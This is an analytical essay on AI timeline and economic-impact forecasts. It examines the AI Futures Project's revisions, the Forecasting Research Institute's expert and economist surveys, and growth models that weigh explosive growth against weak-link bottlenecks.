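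The project's model depends mainly on its date for the automated coder, which it originally estimated using METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, without changing the definition of the milestone. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months, so cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂3), or somewhat less if growth is accelerating. His median for the automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier in the same update, so the lower requirement may account for around a third of the change.

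In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it didn't know which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. It added two other ways to set the threshold. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. This method uses an economic result to date a capability. The project warns that revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing power companies devote to serving customers.

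The project prefers to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the model, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled engineers' speed at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up:

months until an automated coder = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

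Counting from August 2026, this gives a date in spring 2028. In the full model's median case, the requirement is 32, which would add less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift matters more. METR found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought underestimated the effect, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If today's uplift is 1.2, the wait becomes 33 months and the date moves to 2029. Forecasters who agree on the target can therefore differ by a year because they disagree about today's uplift.

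The doubling time is uncertain too. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is the median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is an average from a different survey. Kokotajlo argued that even if employees exaggerate, the trend is informative as long as the exaggeration doesn't grow. He used a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly in deference to other researchers' judgment.

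All three ways of setting the threshold gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for each method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may still have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had already seen the results of the simplified model when he set his uplift parameters.

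| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the automated coder were two years apart, even though they used the same definition and the same model. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed much of the difference in their overall judgment to intuition. It felt natural to Kokotajlo, but not to Lifland, that progress in coding would lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, gave the automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030. His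 version of the model gave 70%, which he thought was too confident.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about how quickly the later milestones would follow. Much depends on how fast AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. Kokotajlo's estimate of that rate is higher than Lifland's, so his later milestones come sooner after the automated coder. In his own forecast, Halstead set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for bottlenecks that the model omits. He also capped the interval in many simulations because the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up hardware development.

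### How superintelligence in 2034 became AGI in 2034

In October 2026, Voss reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034, but the article later gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence. A news summary by The Gentle Light also gives 2034 for superintelligence, and the early 2030s for autonomous coding. The headline had attached the date for superintelligence to AGI, an easier milestone. Kokotajlo's actual median for AGI at the start of 2026 was 2030, so the error made his forecast look about four years later than it was.

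The starting point of 2027 was also misleading. It came from *AI 2027*, the scenario the project published in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was later, and 2027 was only the year he considered most likely. Comparing 2027 with a new median would therefore exaggerate the change even if both dates referred to AGI.

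The 2034 date probably wasn't Kokotajlo's either. After the first press reports, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had changed gradually. The model's public website had been showing results based on Lifland's parameters, and the project switched it to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. The supposed seven-year delay thus appears to combine changes in the milestone, the statistic (from the most likely year to the median) and the forecaster.

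The AI Futures Project's actual revision was smaller. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. By October 2026, the project had moved its forecasts earlier again. In the same month as Voss's article, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* that Kokotajlo saw about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029, five years before the AGI date that Voss's article attributed to him.

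### The revision of November 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) moved the dates much further. All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If that range covers the authors' individual forecasts, their medians for AGI fell on both sides of the end of 2027. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved about three years earlier in under three months. In early 2026, his dates for the automated coder and AGI were three years apart, so new evidence changed the date of one milestone about as much as switching between those two milestones would have.

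The main cause was a METR report, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. The forecasters applied several methods to this and related evidence to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
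| Self-reported gains in labour productivity, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's newer toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

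Davidson's toy model, which is much simpler than his 2023 model, predicts superintelligence in about a year if better algorithms alone can keep AI progress accelerating. The forecasters used this to forecast a superhuman researcher, inferring that one would have to come first. The AI Futures Model's February date moves later if the simulations must also match a lower estimate of acceleration for May 2026. Even so, the methods in the table give dates that span less than a year and a half, far less than the gap between answers to the occupation and task questions in the AI Impacts surveys.

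The spread is narrow partly because several of the methods share evidence, so they will all be wrong if METR's estimate is too high. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. This omission is serious because every date in the table assumes the trend will continue beyond what anyone has observed.

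The revision also casts doubt on the model. In August, even its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, as the forecasters infer from METR's report. One main reason the December 2025 model had given later dates than its predecessor was that it assumed less acceleration before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, that change moved the model in the wrong direction. Lifland and colleagues did not firmly conclude what caused the error. They warned that they had written their post quickly and it might contain mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. Sarma and colleagues had already called for outsiders to test influential compute-based models as rigorously as climate or macroeconomic models, and to compare their predictions with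 what happens.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the new dates move in the right direction but go slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He and the project agree on the milestone and much of the evidence, and their dates differ by perhaps a year.

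## Panels asked about both capability and impact

Most of the capability dates from surveys, platforms and models come from different people than the impact forecasts, so any gap between them may partly reflect who answered. Two projects involving the Forecasting Research Institute avoid this problem by asking the same people about both AI's capabilities and its effects on the economy or society. In one, economists who assume that AI surpasses the best human workers by 2030 still expect fairly ordinary growth two decades later. By contrast, the larger panel of experts in the other seems to think AI could be as important as agriculture before most of them would agree that AGI exists.

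### Three levels of AI in 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The team paid experts $100 an hour, and about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. Participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents.

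Respondents read descriptions of three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Makes rapid but not revolutionary advances in laboratories, with human assistants | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
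| Business | Resolves most customer complaints | Runs projects that last several days | Manages a company as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people | Clean up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing as they go |

According to the instructions, these scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption, and regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from doing everything it can. An ability counted only if some AI system had it, at a cost of no more than a human professional's salary for the same working time, and typically with at least a professional's reliability. The scenarios thus include conditions on cost and reliability that most definitions of AGI leave out. The rapid scenario would probably also meet Karnofsky's condition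 about jobs and wages, in which case transformative AI under his detailed definition would have arrived by the end of 2030.

Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would most often choose each scenario as the best match for the world. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. They therefore gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 61.4%, compared with 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public. Because a scenario only had to be the closest match, economists didn't necessarily expect every ability in the moderate scenario to exist by 2030. Some might have expected excellent software but clumsy robots, for example. Anyone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to assign their probability to that scenario.

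### Growth after rapid progress

The same respondents forecast US economic growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one. The earlier period is a poor test of what very capable AI would do, because it ends almost a year before the date the scenarios describe. By 2045, AI in the rapid scenario would have had these abilities for at least 14 years.

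| Annual US growth, 2045–2049 | Median with no scenario assumed | Median after rapid progress | 10th to 90th percentile after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

(The percentiles are also medians, so 7.0% is the growth rate that the typical economist gave a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.)

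Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' median of 3.5% annual growth would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than the forecast with no scenario assumed. Growth that fast has a precedent, since American growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973. The economy doubles in 20 years at 3.5% growth, and in less than four at 20%, the low end of explosive growth. No group's median comes close to 20%, and neither does the typical respondent's 90th percentile. But a quarter of the AI experts put their 90th percentile at 15.9% or higher, which means they see at least a 10% chance of growth near the explosive range.

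Reweighting affects the economists' result more than the paper's description of "small-to-moderate" differences might suggest. Without it, the economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress would be 4.0%, and the apparent effect of rapid progress would be 1.5 percentage points rather than 1.0. The historical growth figures shown beside the questions may also have pulled answers towards past rates, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. If the economists had expected 20% growth, neither problem would be large enough to hide it.

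The economists expect more disruption to work than to growth. If AI progresses rapidly, their median forecast is that 55% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6% at the start of 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to causes such as an ageing population. Metaculus forecasters expected much larger effects on both growth and work, with growth of about 7% a year and only about 40% of Americans working five years after AGI.

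The economists expect modest growth partly because they think adoption will be slow. They also cite shortages of energy and chips and an ageing population. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. Superforecasters expect only 33% in 2050, which would leave most work hours without AI assistance twenty years after machines became able to run companies.

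The typical economist, then, expects explosive growth to come at least twenty years after human-level AI, if it comes at all. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting his detailed definition would quite likely cause a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. If that transition is measured by growth, most economists in the survey evidently disagree. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, some respondents who expected unusually high growth argued that American GDP might no longer be a relevant statistic in a radically changed world, and some of them thought the United States might no longer exist.

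### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

Forecasters may disagree about future growth because they expect AI to reach different levels of capability, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. In a 2025 review of growth forecasts, Tom Cunningham concluded that sceptics and optimists would mostly agree about the economic consequences if they agreed about how capable AI would become. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the disagreement is mostly about the economic effects of a given level of capability.

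The researchers fitted two probability distributions to each person's growth forecasts, one with no scenario assumed and one assuming rapid progress. From these they worked out what each person must expect if progress is slow or moderate, treating the two as a single scenario. They then pooled everyone's distributions and divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into four parts.

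| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth, given the level of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about growth, given the level of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about the level of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% |

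For 2025–2029, disagreement about the economic effects of AI accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about how capable AI will be accounts for 0.3%. Both are small compared with the uncertainty that individual forecasters reported. An economist who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still be very unsure about growth.

The 0.3% figure is less damaging to Cunningham's view than it looks. In this method,

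variance from disagreement about AI = (extra growth expected from rapid progress)² × variance of forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress

where the extra growth is an average across the whole group. The published shares imply that it was about one percentage point in 2025–2029. If rapid progress adds only one point to growth, two economists who disagree completely about its likelihood will still make similar growth forecasts. If the group had expected it to add ten points, the same disagreement about AI would have produced a hundred times as much variance. The result therefore depends partly on having a panel that expects capable AI to have modest effects.

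Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%, compared with 7% to 20% for rapid progress, and the method counts any resulting difference in growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. This effect is too small to overturn the finding, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points in 2025–2029. By a rough calculation, combining the scenarios accounts for about two points of the 16.1.

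Karger and colleagues also point out that two people who imagine "rapid progress" may be imagining different machines, one barely past the moderate scenario and the other far beyond human ability. Some apparent disagreement about the economy would then be disagreement about AI. They think the effect was limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They accept that their sample may have missed the people in industry with the most extreme expectations.

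Cunningham may therefore be right about the public argument between prominent optimists and sceptics, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed. The survey data are more useful for judging whether agreement on a capability target would bring growth forecasts together, and they suggest that it wouldn't. When all the economists assume rapid AI progress, the standard deviation of their pooled growth forecast for 2045–2049 rises from 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They are less certain about growth in this scenario because it is the least like anything they have seen.

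A second sample gives this reading some support. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In February 2026, LEAP included a shortened version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the original survey (10%). Yet both groups of economists forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029 without assuming a scenario. For 2045–2049, the panel's economists were slightly higher, at 3.0%.

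### An AGI date and an impact scale in the same survey

The panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI and about AI's overall impact on society. To count as AGI for the Forecasting Research Institute, a commercial system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals, as they performed in 2025, on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Failure in a single occupation would be enough to rule a system out. The cost limit of five times the price of human labour is lenient, since many employers would have no reason to use a system that cost four times as much as the people it outperformed. (A footnote to the institute's announcement gives a different definition, based on top human performance across "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.)

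The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Without that assumption, the chance is about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and reaches 50% around 2057.

The impact question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at Level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at Level 8, 24% at Level 9 and 11% at Level 10.

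Experts therefore gave a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040 (24% + 11%), but only about a 20% chance that the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Extending the AGI forecast to 2040 raises it to about 22%. Even if AGI always caused an impact that large immediately, at least 13 of the 35 percentage points would have to come from futures in which the panel had not yet recognised AGI. If these forecasts are taken at face value, the panel thinks transformation may well come before AGI.

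Such a view would be coherent, because AI might transform science or most office work while failing in a few occupations. That would fit Karnofsky's idea that TAI is the easier target. But the figures are not strong evidence that individual panelists hold this view, because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians. If seven out of ten experts gave a 20% chance of an impact at Level 9 or above and the other three gave 70%, the mean would be 35%, but the median would be 20%, the same as the figure for AGI. A minority with very high estimates could therefore produce the whole difference. Comparing each person's two answers would show whether most panelists expect transformation first.

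The meaning of Level 9 is also uncertain. The wave 8 announcement gives agriculture as its example, but *Introducing LEAP* lists the printing press and the Industrial Revolution. A panelist thinking of the printing press could give Level 9 a high probability without expecting anything like Karnofsky's transition.

The panel's economic forecasts suggest that many experts had something less than explosive growth in mind. In February, the median expert gave only a 10% unconditional chance of American growth of 6% or more in 2045–2049. Interpolating the AGI forecasts from wave 8 gives about a 31% chance that the panel will have recognised AGI by 2045. Even if growth of 6% or more happened only in futures with recognised AGI, about two-thirds of those futures would have slower growth. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two waves, but they are hard to reconcile with a 35%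 chance by 2040 of a change that also multiplies growth tenfold. Either the experts count changes that GDP doesn't capture, or some of them answered the two questions inconsistently.

A later wave of the panel, in June and July 2026, asked about growth again and about other kinds of impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. That is a higher chance of very fast growth than the economists gave in the study by Karger and colleagues, but it is conditional on rapid progress. If the chance of rapid progress by 2030 is 20%, the chance of both rapid progress and growth of at least 10% is about 2% (0.2 × 0.1). Rapid progress after 2030 could add to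 the overall chance of such growth. Growth of 10% would be half the lowest rate usually called explosive.

The health forecasts in the same wave are more striking, though not revolutionary by historical standards. The median expert expected about 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million after slow progress. American life expectancy would rise by 16 years between 2023 and 2100, from 79 to 95, compared with a rise of about 13 years over the previous 77 years. Forecasts of life satisfaction hardly differed across scenarios.

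The panel's dates for capability may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that results on AI benchmarks had outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts by the end of 2025. In wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. While the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours. The impact forecasts have not yet been tested in a comparable way. If AI reaches the AGI threshold earlier than the panel expects but the economy responds as slowly as the panel expects, the gap between the two targets will be longer than the forecasts imply.

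Panelists have slightly raised their estimates of AI's impact. Among the experts who answered the impact question in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both times, experts most often chose "technology of the century" as the most likely level, and the share who chose it grew from 38% to 53%.

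### Forecasting what a panel will say

The AGI question is about when panelists will agree that AGI exists, not when it will exist. Similar wording caused a dispute over the panel's first results. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but a reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed that it had asked what percentage of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the world in 2030.

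In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal separated three things a respondent might have been estimating: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid", and the share of panelists who will choose it. A forecast share is not a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

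Even a probability that the panel will choose "rapid" can differ from a belief about AI. In titotal's example, a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They also think the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress were rapid and 20% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

(0.23 × 0.9) + (0.77 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

which is much higher than the respondent's own estimate of rapid progress. Many people probably didn't make this distinction at all. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question. The answers therefore mix several quantities, and nobody can now separate them.

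The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that researchers can score a forecast of the panel's later vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was really "rapid". It also argued that respondents should predict the judgment of a whole panel because one stubborn person might call progress rapid whatever happened. The institute did not think the error had a large effect on the report's main findings. titotal agreed that the criticism concerned only one of 18 questions, but thought readers would care about that question most.

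Karger and colleagues avoided confusing a share with a probability by asking how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice. Their results still depend on what respondents expect a panel to decide. Respondents also saw the earlier panel's average answers of 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. Some may have stayed close to these numbers, although the economists gave a lower figure for rapid progress, which suggests they didn't simply copy the earlier answers.

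The AGI question in wave 8 also asks for a probability, but the panel's judgment affects the date. If a qualifying system appeared in 2038 and most panelists accepted it only in 2042, a forecaster who foresaw both events should answer 2042. The 20% chance by 2039 may therefore understate the chance that AGI will exist by then, which could partly explain why it is lower than the 35% on the impact scale. A panel that was too easily impressed would have the opposite effect. titotal recommends asking people directly what they think will happen and adding a separate question about the panel's verdict. With both answers, researchers could tell how much of a late AGI date reflects the time needed to build the system and how much the time experts will take to recognise it.

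## Why human-level AI might not transform the economy, and why something less might

Economists who assume rapid AI progress by 2030 still expect the American economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. Yet several standard growth models predict 30% or more a year once machines can replace workers. The disagreement is largely about what would still limit production after AI could do most of the work. If a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back everything else, AGI might exist for decades before the economy changes much. But a transformation might also begin without AGI, if machines that only do research can greatly speed up discovery.

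### How replacing labour could make growth explode

An economy with a fixed number of workers can't grow quickly just by building machines. Each new machine adds less than the one before, because fewer workers are free to run it. AI that could do the workers' jobs would remove this limit, because firms could spend part of their output on more AI workers, much as they now spend it on more machines.

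*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) finds a precedent for accelerating growth in the past 10,000 years. For most of that time, a feedback loop operated in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. Growth in gross world product (GWP) first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop, and income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. AI that substituted well for people in both production and research could restore the loop, because higher output would support more AI systems instead of more people.

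A simple curve fitted to the historical data reaches infinite output in 2047, which is one reason to distrust it. Davidson gives more weight to the steady modern trend when predicting the near future, because the recent data are better. He concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the theoretical models and found outcomes ranging from a moderate acceleration in growth to output that approaches infinity in finite time. According to Karger and colleagues, the most extreme results come from models in which AI automates research as well as production. More capital then produces more ideas, which in turn produce more capital.

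Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give a condition for this kind of runaway growth. Once AI has replaced workers, output depends on the level of technology, A, and the stock of capital, K, which now includes the AI workers:

output = A × K^β

If β, the exponent on capital, is 1, doubling the capital stock doubles output. Investment in research also raises the level of technology, A, although ideas get harder to find. They use an estimate in which A rises in the long run with research effort to the power 0.32, so doubling the effort raises A by about 25%. Growth keeps accelerating if 0.32 + β is greater than 1, so β must be above 0.68. In today's economy, where investment can't produce workers, β is only about 0.3, which makes the sum 0.62, too low for runaway growth.

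Explosive growth might not require better technology. In another of their models, A stays fixed, but firms can build AI workers as well as ordinary capital. If each AI worker costs $15,000, the economy grows by more than 30% a year as long as people save at least a fifth of output, which many countries have done. That price assumes that software can match the efficiency of a human brain and that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a brain performs ten times as many, each worker costs $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced for the economy to grow that fast. But hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, which would bring the cost back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, so it applies best to office work.

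Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Karger and colleagues report this as a 50% chance of explosive growth if AI can broadly replace labour, which is a more pessimistic claim. For example, if widespread automation has a 70% chance of happening, a 50% chance of both events implies about a 71% chance of explosive growth given automation (0.5 ÷ 0.7). Erdil and Besiroglu say Davidson's conditional estimate was only 30%.

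### Tasks that hold back the rest

In these models, AI can replace labour in nearly everything. The case against explosive growth usually starts with the tasks that AI can't do. How much those tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and an unlimited supply of some tasks still yields only limited output.

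Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks, workers are equally productive at all of them, and the elasticity is one half. With xᵢ as the amount done of task i, output is

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/xᵢ across all tasks)

If workers start by doing one unit of every task, output is 1. Suppose AI then does unlimited amounts of 90% of the tasks, while the workers who do the other 10% carry on as before. 1/xᵢ falls to zero for the automated tasks and stays at 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.1 and output rises to at most 10. That tenfold increase is less than nine years of growth at 30% a year, after which growth stops unless something else improves.

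This assumes that the displaced workers do nothing useful. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are just as good at them, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. The average of 1/xᵢ falls to 0.01 and output rises a hundredfold, equivalent to nearly 18 years of growth at 30% a year. Real workers would do less well, since an accountant would need retraining to work as an electrician. If the displaced workers were only a tenth as productive in their new tasks, output would rise 19-fold.

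Both results are special cases of formulas in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a draft paper by two Stanford economists. If f is the share of tasks that AI can't do and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) when labour stays in place and (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) when it moves freely. The table gives the largest possible rise for the shares of work used in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey.

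| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, labour stays | Elasticity 0.5, labour moves | Elasticity 0.3, labour stays | Elasticity 0.3, labour moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Under Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages, AI would count as transformative once it could do about half of paid work. In this example, AI that capable makes the economy at most four times as large. A fourfold rise over 20 years is about 7% growth a year, well short of explosive. The speed of the change matters as much as its size. A hundredfold rise means 26% growth a year if it takes 20 years, but less than 10% if it takes 50.

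Erdil and Besiroglu use the hundredfold figure to argue that growth could explode even if a tenth of tasks resisted automation. They consider this the weakest of their three arguments, partly because automated tasks would be cheap but not free. If AI supplied only nine times as much input as people do now, even full automation would raise output only about tenfold. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than there are human workers. Nobody knows the right elasticity either. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but these measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks.

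With that lower figure, even automating all cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth in Jones and Tonetti's calculation, which assumes that cognitive tasks account for a third of GDP and that AI does them with infinite productivity. A system that could do all cognitive work would meet the AI Futures Project's definition of AGI, so this is an example of AGI without a transformation. But the calculation holds the inputs to all other tasks fixed. In the simplified model above, letting the freed third of inputs move to the remaining tasks raises the gain from 19% to about 78% (1.5 to the power 1/0.7, minus 1). That is still a one-off gain, which twenty years of 3% growth would match.

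### Weak links over time

Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. However, he argues that large gains will come only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

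To estimate how long this might take, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation produces ideas, and ideas produce more automation. They ran it with machines improving at two speeds.

| | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the medium term | 2.5% a year by 2075 | About 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040 |
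| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the existing trend | Infinite, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

In the slow version, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people must always do 3% of them. In the fast version, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

The results depend on how quickly automation has happened in the past, which is hard to measure. The two economists asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each sector, and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". Their baseline estimate is that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT overstated automation by a factor of two, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points. The draft's numbers are also provisional, and some have since changed.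 Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk include a faster version of the computer-industry simulation, in which growth reaches 13% in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

That complaint points to a problem with using these simulations to measure the gap between AGI and TAI. The model has no arrival date for AGI. Machines get better at each task, and firms adopt them as soon as they are cheaper than people. Growth is slow in the model mainly because machines take decades to become good enough at the last tasks. If a system that could do every task, including physical ones, appeared in 2030 at a competitive price, the same model would predict explosive growth soon afterwards. The simulations therefore support a long gap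 only if AGI is defined to exclude some essential work, such as everything that requires a body.

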